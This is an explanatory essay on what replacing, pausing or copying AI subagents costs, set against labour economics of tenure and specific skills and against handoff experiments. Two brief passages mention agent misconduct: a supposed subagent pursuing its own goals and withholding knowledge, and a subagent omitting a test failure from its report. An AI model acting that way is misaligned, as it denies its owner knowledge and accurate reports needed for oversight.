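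Concentrating work on a few agents also makes it harder to learn which matches are good. Clients discover whether a newcomer is good only if someone hires it, and newcomers get fewer chances when an established agent never has to turn work away. A client that always picks the agent with the best record may never find a better one. An orchestrator could avoid this by giving a small share of its low-risk tasks to untried models.

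AI-Work leaves out much of what makes replacement costly. In the main experiments, a formula calculates work quality from the agent's hidden skill. Agents do not hand over unfinished work, clients do not check results, and computing time is free. Each job is also separate, so the simulation cannot show whether a client would benefit from keeping the same agent. Chiu and colleagues intend the simulation for studying mechanisms, not for forecasting.

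Real marketplaces for AI agents, such as ClawGig and Dotblack, appeared in early 2026. Chiu and colleagues observe that new agents can join them cheaply, but that quality checks are limited and reputation systems are still basic. A client may therefore find it harder to identify a good agent there than a good worker on an established site for human freelancers.

### A market of interchangeable specialists

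In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) expect assessment and replacement to be much easier. They predict that in fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as law, medicine and software, large firms will give way to markets of highly specialised agents. A user would state a goal, a thin layer of shared software would turn it into tasks, and competing agents would carry them out. Agents that performed poorly would be "replaced instantly", because switching would cost little. If they are right, a charge to keep teams stable would defeat the purpose of the market.

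If 50 agents each need a separate connection to every other agent, developers have to maintain 1,225 connections. With a shared protocol, such as the Model Context Protocol, they need only 50, and adding another agent takes one new connection instead of 50.

This makes an agent easy to plug in, but a client still needs to know which agent to plug in. Klein and Wieczorek accept that the argument depends on the cost of checking the work. They write the cost of checking a task that involves k agents as

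bk^γ + dqk²,

where b and d are constants. The first term is the cost of checking each agent's part. It grows more slowly than the number of agents if γ is below 1, which requires tests that people can reuse from task to task. The second term is the cost of checking that the parts fit together, and q is the share of agents whose work depends on one another's.

If b and d are 1, γ is 0.5 and q is 0.1, then with 4 agents, checking the separate parts costs 2 and checking the fit costs 1.6. With 16 agents, the first cost doubles to 4 and the second rises to 25.6. The prediction is therefore most plausible for work that agents can do separately and that someone can easily review or undo, such as research. Klein and Wieczorek exclude tightly connected work, such as keeping a bank's central ledger. The codebase migration falls in between, because the services are separate but have to work together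 at the end.

Even with good checks, a client cannot identify poor performers instantly. A test may show for certain that one piece of work is wrong, but one failure has a weight of only 1.5 per cent in the earlier example. The sensible response is often to reject the work and try again, perhaps with the same agent. Chiu and colleagues suggest that if checks were perfect and free, clients would not need reputations and agents would compete only on price. Clients could then replace agents instantly, but this would matter much less because they could refuse to pay for bad work.

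When checks are imperfect, a client has to rely on an agent's record, so the concentration in AI-Work matters. When there are many types of job, the work is spread among more agents, which fits the prediction of a market of specialists. But even if work is spread evenly across the whole market, each speciality may have only one agent with a good record, which leaves a client no proven replacement for that agent.

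Klein and Wieczorek also give a reason why specialists may not be interchangeable. They argue that an agent embedded in a company's work learns from the company's emails, documents and negotiations, for example why certain contracts fail. Competitors cannot easily copy this knowledge, which gives the agent a lasting advantage. But a client that replaces the agent loses the knowledge, unless it owns the records and can pass them on to the next agent. Switching costs are therefore most likely to be low for agents that have learned little about their client.

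The evidence for the prediction is still thin. Klein and Wieczorek mention that developers can connect new tools quickly through a shared protocol and swap one search provider or drafting model for another without changing what the user sees. These examples concern the cost of connecting agents, not how long a client takes to notice that a replacement is worse. Klein and Wieczorek, who disclose that they founded a company building infrastructure for such systems, leave a full test to future work, for which they propose tracking whether coordination costs per task stay stable as the number of agents grows. To test the claim about instant replacement, researchers would also need to record how many tasks clients gave each agent before dropping it, and whether its successor did better.

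## What a human worker's tenure is worth

In Jovanovic's model, good matches last, but the worker is no more productive after ten years than on the first day. Long employment may also be valuable because workers learn things that are useful only in that job. When a worker leaves, the employer loses that knowledge and has to pay for someone else to acquire it.

### General and specific skills

In *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), Becker distinguished general from specific training. General training makes a worker more productive at many firms, as when the army trains a machinist whom aircraft manufacturers later want to hire. Specific training, such as learning how one organisation works, builds specific human capital, which is worth less at other firms.

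The distinction affects who pays for training. Other firms will bid for a worker with a general skill, so the worker's wage rises as much as their productivity, and an employer that paid for the training gets nothing back. Workers therefore pay for general training themselves, by accepting low wages while they learn. The American armed forces were an exception, since they paid much of the cost and then paid skilled people less than civilian employers did. As Becker notes, the forces recruited trainees easily but struggled to keep them. Well over 90 per cent of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the forces.

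Other firms will not pay for a skill that is useful only to the current employer, so either the employer or the worker could pay for the training and keep the return. But the side that didn't pay would then lose nothing if the worker quit or was fired.

Suppose a job lasts two years and an untrained worker produces 100 a year at any firm. Training costs 20 in the first year and raises the worker's output to 120 in the second, but only at the firm that provided it. Becker assumes that competition leads firms to train until the return just covers the cost. Here both are 20, if we ignore interest. The table shows three ways to divide the cost, and what each side would lose if they parted after the first year.

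| Who pays for training | First-year wage | Second-year wage | Worker's loss | Firm's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 100 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Worker | 80 | 120 | 20 | 0 |
| Half each | 90 | 110 | 10 | 10 |

If the firm pays the whole cost, an outside offer of 101 can draw the worker away from a job in which they produce 120. If the worker pays the whole cost, the firm gains by dismissing them as soon as their output falls to 119, even though they would produce only 100 elsewhere. If they share the cost, the worker turns down any offer below 110, and the firm keeps the worker unless output falls by more than 10.

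Becker's formula for the first-year wage is

W = MP − (1 − a)C,

where MP is what the worker could produce without spending time on training, C is the full cost of training and a is the firm's share of the return. With a at 0.5, this gives 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 90. Workers pay the same share of the cost as they receive of the return. The best division depends on how strongly pay affects quitting and how strongly profits affect dismissals.

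Sharing does not prevent every wasteful separation. If the worker's output fell to 105, the firm would save 5 by dismissing them, but the worker would lose 10. A firing cost of 10 would prevent this dismissal, because the firm would then dismiss the worker only if they produced less than the 100 they could produce elsewhere. This is an argument for firing costs in human employment, at least where the two sides cannot renegotiate the wage. It does not apply to a subagent, which has no wage to lose.

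### Labour as a partly fixed cost

Walter Oi developed a similar idea in a 1962 article, which is quoted at length in *Walter Oi and the Productivity Puzzle* (2016), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money. Oi treated labour as a partly fixed input, because an employer pays wages for as long as a worker stays but pays for recruitment and training only once. Becker also counts recruitment as a specific investment, since agency fees and interviews lose their value to the firm when the worker leaves.

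Oi (1983), in *The Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor*, summarises the model, in which a firm hires until the last worker brings in W + q, where W is the wage and q is the fixed cost spread over the worker's expected stay. Suppose the wage is 2,000 a month, the fixed cost is 6,000 and the expected stay is 24 months. Ignoring interest, q is 250 a month, so the firm hires only someone who will bring in at least 2,250 a month. Once it has spent the 6,000, it keeps the worker as long as they bring in more than 2,000 a month. If the expected stay were 48 months, q would fall to 125, and the firm would also hire someone who brought in 2,125.

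Employment should therefore be steadier, and fewer people should leave, in occupations where q is a large part of the total cost. Oi reports that tests generally confirmed both predictions.

### Do wages rise with tenure?

If workers receive part of the return on specific skills, their pay should rise with tenure as well as with general experience. In the example with shared costs, a second-year worker earns 110, while a newcomer with the same general skills could earn 100. Mincer and Jovanovic (1979), in *Labor Mobility and Wages*, roughly estimated that half of wage growth over a working life came from general experience, a quarter from experience specific to a firm and a quarter from moving between firms.

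Long-serving workers earn more than newcomers, but part of the difference arises because good matches between workers and jobs last longer. Suppose half of all new jobs are good matches that pay 110, half are poor matches that pay 100, and no wage changes. Each year, 10 per cent of the good matches and 40 per cent of the poor ones end. After five years, about 88 per cent of the surviving jobs are good matches, and their average wage is 108.8, compared with 105 in new jobs. Five years of tenure therefore seems to raise pay by 3.7 per cent, although nobody has had a raise. The effect of tenure is also overstated if more productive people change jobs less often.

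Altonji and Shakotko (1985), in *Do Wages Rise With Job Seniority?*, tried to remove this bias by using changes in tenure within each job. If worker and match quality stay the same throughout a job, they cannot explain why pay differs between its early and late years. Altonji and Shakotko found that tenure itself had little effect on wages, with ten years raising pay by about 7 per cent in their preferred estimate. They attributed most wage growth to general experience and moves to better jobs.

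In 1991, Robert Topel used similar data and arrived at about 25 per cent. He measured how fast wages grew within jobs, then subtracted the growth due to general experience, which he estimated from starting pay in new jobs.

A later paper with the same title as Altonji and Shakotko's, *Do Wages Rise with Job Seniority?*, attributes the gap to differences in method. For example, Topel paired wages with tenure from a different year and used a separate survey to adjust for the general rise in wages over time. The earlier data imply that ten years of tenure raise wages by about 12 per cent, and even this is probably too high because of how all the studies measured wages.

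Part of the remaining return may come from experience in the industry rather than with the employer. *Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile* finds that the return to tenure almost disappears after accounting for a worker's total experience in the industry, though the result varies by occupation. Becker had anticipated skills such as carpentry, which is useful throughout the construction industry, so a carpenter can leave one builder for another without losing much.

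These results suggest that staying with one employer has at most a modest effect on pay. But wages reflect only the worker's share of the return. If the firm pays for all the training in the two-year example, the wage stays at 100 even though the worker produces 20 more than an untrained newcomer. Measuring the full value of tenure therefore requires evidence on what firms lose when people leave.

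### What unexpected deaths reveal

Firms that lose many workers may do badly because of something that also made the workers leave, such as poor management. Jäger and Heining (2022), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, avoided this problem by studying about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers at small German firms. They excluded people who had been in hospital or had taken long sick leave in the previous five years, and compared each firm with a similar one where nobody had died.

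After a worker died, firms made only about 0.4 extra hires on average in the first year, and the remaining workers' pay rose by about 0.6 per cent. If new recruits were perfect substitutes, a firm would have replaced the worker who died and had no reason to pay anyone else more. The remaining workers also became slightly more likely to stay. If the raise had only compensated them for a less pleasant workplace, they should have been more likely to leave.

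The effect on colleagues also depended on their field. When someone in a highly specialised occupation died, colleagues in the same broad field earned about €320 more the following year, while those in other fields earned about €360 less. Colleagues in the same field could do some of the missing work, and those in other fields presumably became less productive without it.

A simple calculation indicates how much firms will pay to avoid replacing people. Over five years, firms paid each remaining worker an average of €527 more and gained 0.018 years of extra work from each. That is about €28,000, or roughly a year's salary, per extra year of work from an existing employee. Using a fuller model, Jäger and Heining estimate that replacing one more worker costs between 2.3 and 3 annual salaries, or about one if some of the extra pay was for longer hours.

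These figures are much higher than the eight weeks of pay Muehlemann and Pfeifer found in a survey of German firms. Surveys count what firms spend on recruitment and training, while the response to a worker's death also reflects the loss of that worker's knowledge and fit with the job. But the higher figures depend on a model in which a small change in pay implies a large cost, so it is more certain that replacement is expensive than how expensive it is.

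Long tenure may not be the main reason, however. The death of a long-serving worker seemed to have a larger effect than that of a recent recruit, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference between local labour markets was clearer. When the worker who died had specialised skills, pay for colleagues in the same field rose by about €440 where few people nearby did that work, and by about €110 where many did. An employer can find someone hard to replace simply because candidates are scarce, which isn't a problem for an orchestrator that can start another copy of the same model.

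Oi argued in 1983 that specific human capital matters only at firms with a thousand or more employees. The firms Jäger and Heining studied had no more than 30 full-time workers when selected for the study, so replacing people can be expensive at small firms too.

### Knowing the people you work with

Part of what people learn in a job is how to work with particular colleagues. *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (Huckman and Staats, 2013) describes research, conducted with David Upton, on 1,004 projects at Wipro, a software services company. The researchers measured familiarity by counting how often team members had worked together over the previous three years, adjusted for team size. When familiarity was 50 per cent higher, teams produced 19 per cent fewer defects and deviated 30 per cent less from their budgets.

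Familiarity with a team is different from tenure at a company. The original study, *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (2009), found that team familiarity and experience in a particular role both helped performance, but years at the company had no consistent relationship with it. In *Unpacking Team Familiarity*, a study of a large Indian software company, familiarity helped more if people had gained it by working in the same place. A company can therefore lose much of the benefit of familiarity by reshuffling its teams, even if nobody leaves.

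The Wipro results are correlations, and managers may keep teams together because they perform well. Huckman and Staats also mention that 73 per cent of commercial aviation incidents occur on a crew's first day together, but this means little without knowing what share of flights take place on a first day. A NASA study offers better evidence. It found that tired crews who knew each other made about half as many errors as rested crews who did not. But basketball teams with too much familiarity made more errors, perhaps because opponents could predict their moves, and creative teams may benefit more from new members with fresh ideas.

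Surgeons who work at several hospitals allow a closer comparison, because the same person works in different settings. Huckman and Pisano (2006) found that a heart surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of operations the surgeon had recently performed there, but not with the number performed elsewhere. A surgeon's general skill should be the same everywhere, so the improvement probably came from knowing the staff, equipment and routines at that hospital.

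### When written procedures replace experience

Turnover can also be costly in jobs that require less training. Kuhn and Yu (2021) found that departures reduced sales in small retail teams. But the loss depends partly on how the employer organises the work. Ton and Huckman (2008) studied a large American retail chain's stores over four years and found that turnover was generally associated with lower profit margins and worse customer service. It did much less harm in stores that closely followed the chain's set procedures.

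Managers who enforce procedures may also be better managers in other ways, so the procedures may not explain the whole effect. Still, the result is plausible, because a new employee can follow written procedures without having learned them from the person who left. If a manual allowed a newcomer in the two-year example to produce 115 immediately, losing the trained worker would reduce output by 5 instead of 20. The main qualification to the case for long tenure is that an employer can keep specific knowledge without keeping the worker who has it.

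### Bringing a former worker back

An employer can also recover specific skills by rehiring the person who has them. Fujita and Moscarini (2017) found that over 40 per cent of American workers who left a job and became unemployed later returned to the same employer. Many separations are therefore less costly than they look.

In Becker's theory, a firm may keep trained workers through a temporary fall in demand, even at a loss, because it fears that they will take other jobs. If the workers share in the return on their skills, they have a reason to wait for the firm to recall them, so the firm can lay them off with less risk of losing them.

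An orchestrator can pause a subagent and save its context without the risk that the subagent will take another job. In the earlier example of a migration that alternates between database and interface work, swapping specialists cost too much to be worthwhile. If the orchestrator could restart the previous specialist for $0.20 instead of paying $1.50 for a new one, that specialist would need to add only $0.04 per task (2 × 0.1 × $0.20) to justify a swap. It adds $0.20, so the orchestrator should swap every time the work changes. A charge that treated each restart as a new hire would discourage these useful swaps.

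### How specific investment creates dependence

Specific skills give the worker and the employer a reason to stay together, but also power over each other. Becker quotes Alfred Marshall's example of a head clerk whose knowledge is useful to only one business. If the clerk left, the business might lose several times his salary, while he could probably not earn half of it elsewhere. Both would accept a wide range of salaries rather than part, so the salary depends on how they bargain.

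At first, a buyer can choose among many bidders. Once the buyer and the chosen supplier have made investments that are useful only in their relationship, the other bidders are no longer close substitutes, and the two sides depend on each other. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) analysed the hold-up that can result.

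This could happen between agents with different owners. Suppose a company has ten services to migrate, and several vendors offer agents that will do the work for $50 per service. The company can save $20 per service, or $200 in total, by spending $100 to adapt its testing tools to one vendor's agent. But once it has spent the $100, that vendor can raise its price to almost $70. The company still won't switch to a $50 rival, because it would lose the $20 saving. The higher price cancels out nearly all of the $200, so the company ends up almost $100 worse off than if it had never adapted its tools. If it expects this, it won't adapt them, and will miss a net saving of $100.

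The vendor faces the same risk if it pays for its agent to study the company's code, because the company can then demand a lower price for work that uses this knowledge. Agreeing a price for all ten services in advance would protect both sides, but this is difficult if they cannot specify the work. The vendor's reputation may also restrain it, though Oi points out that the firm must last long enough to have a reputation worth protecting. A company that keeps its own copy of what the agent has learned is in a stronger position, because it can give the copy to a competing vendor.

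Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued that firms often solve the hold-up problem by bringing both sides under one owner. An employer cannot own its workers, and Becker notes that American courts largely regarded long-term labour contracts as involuntary servitude. Employers therefore use other methods, such as sharing the return on training with workers or offering pensions that workers partly lose if they leave early. General training may also help, since *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002) finds that it reduces hold-up in specific training.

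An orchestrator and the subagents copied from it already have the same owner, who pays for everything a subagent learns and receives the whole return. A subagent that knows the billing service better than any other agent has no income of its own, so it gains nothing by demanding a higher price, and it cannot leave for a rival. The owner can also copy its context to give other agents the same knowledge. The owner and the subagent therefore have nothing to bargain over unless the subagent pursues its own goals and withholds what it knows, which designers cannot entirely rule out.

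The owner can therefore invest in a subagent's knowledge without paying it to stay. But if the model belongs to another company, the owner may still face hold-up. For example, that company could raise its price after the owner has spent months adapting instructions and tools to the model.

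## What is lost when a software agent is replaced

Unlike an employer who loses a trained worker, the owner of a software agent can keep what the agent learned on the job, because it exists as text or files. The loss from replacing an agent depends on what the owner saves and how well another agent can use it.

### The parts of a running agent

A running agent has four parts. Its model weights are the numbers that hold what the model learned in training. Its instructions describe its role and tools. Its stored files, such as code, test results and notes, are kept outside the context window. Its accumulated context is the text that has built up in the window since the agent started.

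| Part | After replacement | After copying | After a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Unchanged if the successor runs the same model | The same in every copy | Unchanged |
| Instructions | Available to the successor | The same in every copy | Unchanged |
| Stored files | Available to the successor | Shared, so copies may overwrite each other's changes | Still there, but other agents may have changed them |
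| Accumulated context | Gone unless someone saves it | The same at first, then different in each copy | Intact if someone saves the text |

An ordinary replacement risks losing only the context the agent has accumulated. Working on a task does not normally change the model's weights, so no general skill is lost when a subagent is dismissed. By contrast, an employer who loses an experienced machinist loses the machinist's skill as well as their knowledge of the factory.

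A pause does not harm the context either. The model's next step depends on the text it is given, so an agent restarted with the same text a week later can continue as if it had not paused, unless the files have changed.

### The price of rereading a context

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, a model for long and demanding tasks, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A successor that reads 200,000 tokens of earlier context therefore costs $1.60 to bring up to date. For comparison, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model cost an average of $6.72 per task at High effort on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough for a real project to accept.

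An agent that stays also has to reread its context, and far more often. A language model keeps no memory between steps, so it receives the whole context again each time the agent runs a command or opens a file. At full price, each step would cost $1.60 for an agent with 200,000 tokens of context.

Prompt caching avoids most of this cost. The provider briefly stores the results of processing a text, so the model can reuse them when the same text is sent again. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, processing and storing text for Fable 5.2 costs $10 per million tokens, and rereading it costs $0.20, or 2.5 per cent of the ordinary price. The 200,000 tokens then cost $2.00 to process and store, and $0.04 to reread at each step.

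Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. After 100 steps the context holds 200,000 tokens, but the agent has read 10.1 million in total. This would cost $80.80 at full price but $3.98 with caching, of which $2.00 is for storing new text and $1.98 for rereading old text.

Even with the discount, an old agent costs more per step than a new one. Suppose the agent with 200,000 tokens writes a 5,000-token brief for a successor, which also has to read 45,000 tokens of files. The brief costs $0.20 to write, and the successor's first 50,000 tokens cost $0.50 to process and store. Each later step costs $0.03 less because the successor carries 150,000 fewer tokens, so the replacement recovers its $0.70 cost after 24 steps.

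More generally, let K be the cost of each replacement, g the number of tokens each step adds and c the price of rereading one token. Over a life of T steps, an agent carries an average of about gT/2 added tokens. The cost per step of replacing agents and rereading this added text is therefore

K/T + cgT/2,

which is lowest when

T = √(2K/(cg)).

With the figures above, the best tenure is about 59 steps. If the successor also had to spend $2.10 rediscovering what the brief left out, K would quadruple, but the best tenure would only double, to 118 steps.

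The price of cached text matters just as much. On most of Anthropic's other models, rereading it costs 10 per cent of the ordinary price instead of 2.5 per cent, which would reduce the best tenure in the example from 59 steps to 30.

Some price lists give a stronger incentive to replace agents. Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model for simple tasks, once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, including cached text. An orchestrator using this model would save money by retiring a subagent just before its prompt reached that limit.

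### What pausing and copying cost

By default, Anthropic keeps cached results for five minutes after their last use. If an agent with 200,000 tokens of context pauses for longer, it keeps its text but loses the cached results, so its next step costs $2.00 instead of $0.04.

The owner can pay $3.20 instead of $2.00 to store the text for an hour. This is worthwhile if the chance of a pause of between five minutes and an hour is above about 61 per cent. The owner can also keep the cache alive by sending a minimal request every five minutes. Each request costs $0.04, so for pauses of up to about four hours this is cheaper than reloading.

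An agent that keeps checking whether something has happened can cost more than one that stops. Checking once a minute whether its tests have finished costs $2.40 an hour. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), notes from a developers' event, mentions that the software company Intercom reportedly spent about 60 per cent of its tokens on checking proposed code changes. Speakers at the event recommended waking an agent only when it has something to do.

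A paused agent otherwise costs little. Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour while an agent is running on its hosted service and nothing while the agent is idle. An employer that keeps trained workers through a quiet period usually has to go on paying them.

Caching also makes copying an agent cheap. Ten agents that start with the same 200,000 tokens can reread them for $0.40 in total, whereas processing and storing the text separately for each would cost $20. The saving requires the text to be identical from the beginning, and the text begins with the tools and the instructions. If a successor gets corrected instructions, reading the same history therefore costs the full price.

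### Eight agents in a row

These calculations don't show how much a successor can learn from a short brief. On real work, it is hard to tell whether an agent failed to understand something or failed to write it down. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) avoids this problem by using 56 small artificial worlds, each with hidden rules that fit in a 300-character note.

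In one world, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one further move first. If the agent takes more than three moves, everything stops. The agent has to complete the operation four times, with no explanation of any of this on the screen.

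An agent plays until it reaches the goal, breaks a fatal rule or runs out of moves. Liu calls each attempt a life and scores it from 0 to 5 by how far the agent got. The next life has the same rules but a different starting position, so remembering a successful sequence of moves does not help. A test model reached the goal in 95.8 per cent of lives with a note stating the rules and in 0.6 per cent without one. A low score therefore reflects missing knowledge more than an inability to use it.

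Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. Both setups met the same situations in the same order.

All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of them, the single agent reached the goal in 82 per cent of its last four lives, compared with 65 per cent for the chain. Across the models, between 19 and 48 per cent of what the single agent gained from experience was lost in the chain. For four of the six, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did after four lives. The other two chains were further behind.

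#### Separating the causes

The chain differs from the single agent in several ways. The agent changes, a short note replaces the full history, and each agent knows about earlier lives only from the previous note. Liu used two more chains to separate these effects. In one, each new agent received the complete record of all earlier lives instead of a note. In the other, each new agent still received a note of only 300 characters, but the agent writing it could consult the complete record.

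The table shows how much each difference contributed, in points on the five-point scale. It covers three models, each on the ten worlds where it lost most.

| Model | Changing the agent | Shortening the record once | Writing notes from earlier notes | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

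Replacing the agent did not clearly hurt performance. The differences for Sol and Terra could be due to chance, and Astra's fresh agents did slightly better than the agent that had been there from the start. New agents could catch up from a record of screens and actions, without the earlier agents' reasoning. People are often hard to replace because they know more than they can put into words, but these agents showed no sign of that problem.

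Writing notes from earlier notes accounted for 82 per cent of Astra's loss and 70 per cent of Sol's, but only 40 per cent of Terra's. Terra is a weaker model and was also worse at summarising a full record. These figures come from the worlds with the largest losses, which may exaggerate them. Across all 56 worlds, letting the writer consult the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points Sol lost, or about 61 per cent.

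#### Why the notes fall short

An agent can only write down what it has worked out, and some rules take several runs to discover. The unreliable test in the codebase migration would cause the same problem. A subagent that sees the test fail once will probably blame its own change, fix something else and leave the failure out of its report. If the next three subagents do the same, nobody learns that the test fails at random, though anyone who compared the four test logs could see it.

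Liu's results fit this explanation. Sol lost only 0.03 points on worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, but 1.01 points on those it solved after the fourth life or never solved. The chain had more trouble reaching conclusions than passing them on. A correct fact in one of Sol's notes was also in the next 89 per cent of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next only 14 per cent of the time.

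Stronger models may only move these losses to harder work. Astra and Sol lost little in the worlds that were hardest for the weaker models to hand over, but they lost more in worlds that the weaker models could barely learn.

Telling the writer to revise the old note, or to list what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open, made little difference. Longer notes helped. On its ten worst worlds, Sol's chain scored 1.65 with notes of 300 characters and 3.83 with 1,500, but no higher with 3,000. A writer that could consult the record scored 3.47 with only 300 characters.

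Liu therefore recommends keeping the raw record outside the context window and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Liu describes the cost of this as storage, but reading the record also costs money. If each assignment leaves 25,000 tokens, the eighth agent must read 175,000 tokens from earlier assignments, which costs $1.40 at the full price of Fable 5.2.

The loss may be much larger or smaller in real work, because the worlds are artificial and 300 characters is a severe limit. In a similar experiment with video games, chains of people learned about as well as individuals, although the successors did not face a new starting position each time.

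The same loss can occur without replacement. When a persistent subagent's context window fills up, many systems condense the older text into a summary, and later summarise that summary along with newer text. After several rounds, the subagent may have less information about its early work than a new one that reads the original record.

### Teams of models that trained together

A replacement can also disrupt the agents that stay. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models together in teams, where they take turns adding to a shared text. The training changed the models' weights, so each one learned to respond to the messages its particular teammates write.

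In one experiment, Xie and colleagues trained a team of three models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. After 20 rounds, they replaced the smallest model with a newer, stronger one of 8 billion parameters. The team's score on AIME24, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, immediately fell by 18 per cent, then recovered gradually with further training.

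They also tried training the newcomer before it joined, using 500 samples of the team's shared text, until its replies were statistically close to those of the model it was replacing. This removed most of the drop, and after the same amount of further training, the team performed much better than the one with the direct swap. Preparing the newcomer was also more efficient than restarting the whole team's training.

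In this experiment, the team lost a different kind of specific human capital. The remaining models had adapted to the one that left, so part of what they had learned became less useful. A handoff note would not help, because the adaptation is in their weights. This adaptation resembles the familiarity that made software teams at Wipro more productive, and it explains how a stronger newcomer can make a team worse at first.

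Even training a model that stays in the team can cause a mismatch with its teammates. Suppose the models train one after another, all using conversations recorded before any of them changed. The later a model trains, the more of its teammates have changed since the recording. In a team of n models, there are n(n − 1)/2 cases of a model learning from a teammate's outdated behaviour, or 3 cases for three models and 28 for eight.

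Xie and colleagues' method records new conversations after each model is trained and limits how much a model can change at once. A team of eight small models trained this way answered 87.9 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, another mathematics test, compared with 58.7 per cent when trained on the old recordings.

Subagents that run the same general-purpose model with different instructions have not adapted to one another in this way. An owner who trains agents as a team does incur a cost when replacing one, but can avoid much of it by preparing the new agent.

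### What an agent loses by staying

A longer context can also make an agent's work worse. In Liu's experiment, fresh GPT-6 Astra agents given the full record scored 0.49 points higher than the long-serving agent. This may be because the long-serving agent's context still contained its own mistaken guesses, which the record left out. But the difference is only just large enough to rule out chance, and neither of the other two models clearly showed it.

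*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a longer context more directly. The researchers gave agents 64 long tasks and written guides to parts of them. An agent could either load a guide into its own context and follow it, or start a subagent that read the guide in a fresh context and returned only the result. When the researchers lengthened the context by adding descriptions of irrelevant tools, accuracy held up better with subagents.

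The experiment is only indirect evidence about agents that stay for a long time, because it tested irrelevant tool descriptions, whereas an agent's own history may help with its next task. In the test of AOrchestra, subagents similarly did better with a selection from the orchestrator's context than with all of it.

The subagents' fresh context windows did not always help. When the guides failed to specify what a subagent needed and what it should return, loading the guides into the main agent's context worked at least as well. Subagents also used substantially more tokens in total.

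Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that, in several companies' systems, a single agent with guides of this kind frequently did better work than a group of specialised subagents, often at a lower cost. It still recommends subagents when a growing context measurably harms results, or when tasks can run in parallel and nobody needs their contexts afterwards. The owner therefore has to measure how quickly an agent's work on its own tasks gets worse as its context grows.

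A small drop in a subagent's success rate can cost more than the tokens needed to replace it. Suppose a successfully migrated service is worth $20, and an old subagent's success rate is 5 percentage points below that of a well-briefed successor. Keeping the old subagent then costs $1 per service on average, compared with $0.70 for the replacement in the earlier example. But if the brief omits something that lowers the successor's success rate by 5 points, the two perform equally well and the replacement gains nothing.

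Past context can also narrow an agent's view. Clement Pang developed Intent, an open-source system for running large numbers of agents. In his experience, as reported by Wroblewski, reviewers that had not seen the discussion behind a piece of code regularly suggested an option the original agent had never considered.

### Short-lived agents and a lasting record

If a newcomer can do as well as an experienced agent by reading the same record, an owner can treat agents as disposable and maintain the record instead. Some large projects already work roughly this way.

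In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records how each statement depends on smaller ones and which statements still need a proof.

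*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a repeat of the project with 1,000 agents and no Prove2Me. One agent led and 999 helped. They submitted their proofs to a shared repository, where a program checked them, and used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. The team took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first project.

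The agents also ran a newer model and started with 47 results from the earlier proof, so the database was not the only reason for the improvement. The experiment was also meant to test whether such a large team could coordinate itself, so it is only indirect evidence about replacing agents.

Proofs are unusually easy to hand over to a replacement agent. A theorem states exactly what it assumes and what follows, and a computer can check its proof, so the new agent can use it without knowing who proved it or how. The agent has no similar guarantee that the notes from a half-finished codebase migration are complete or correct.

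In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, or about 125 sessions per agent and $10 per session. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could build the Linux kernel, so agents that share a body of code can complete a large project over many separate sessions.

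#### Planning for agents to fail

A very large team cannot rely on every agent lasting. If each of 1,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down during a project, ten will break down on average, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 23,000.

Designers of computer networks have dealt with this problem for decades by keeping duplicate data and spare machines, so that work can continue when one machine fails. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* that agents in a team, like computers in a network, each see only part of the situation, work at the same time, coordinate through messages and sometimes fail.

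The comparison also helps to identify where handoffs matter. If a share p of a job can run in parallel on s agents, Amdahl's law limits the gain in speed to

1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Five agents can finish a job up to 3.6 times as fast as one agent if 90 per cent of the work can be done in parallel, but only up to 1.2 times as fast if 20 per cent can. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested this with teams of up to five agents on sets of 20 programming tasks. Larger teams helped more when more of the tasks could run in parallel, though the gains generally stayed below the theoretical limit.

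The orchestrator can replace agents freely between independent tasks because there is little to hand over. When each task depends on the last, every change of agent requires a handoff, and extra agents save little time. The quality of the record therefore matters most in jobs that benefit least from a large team.

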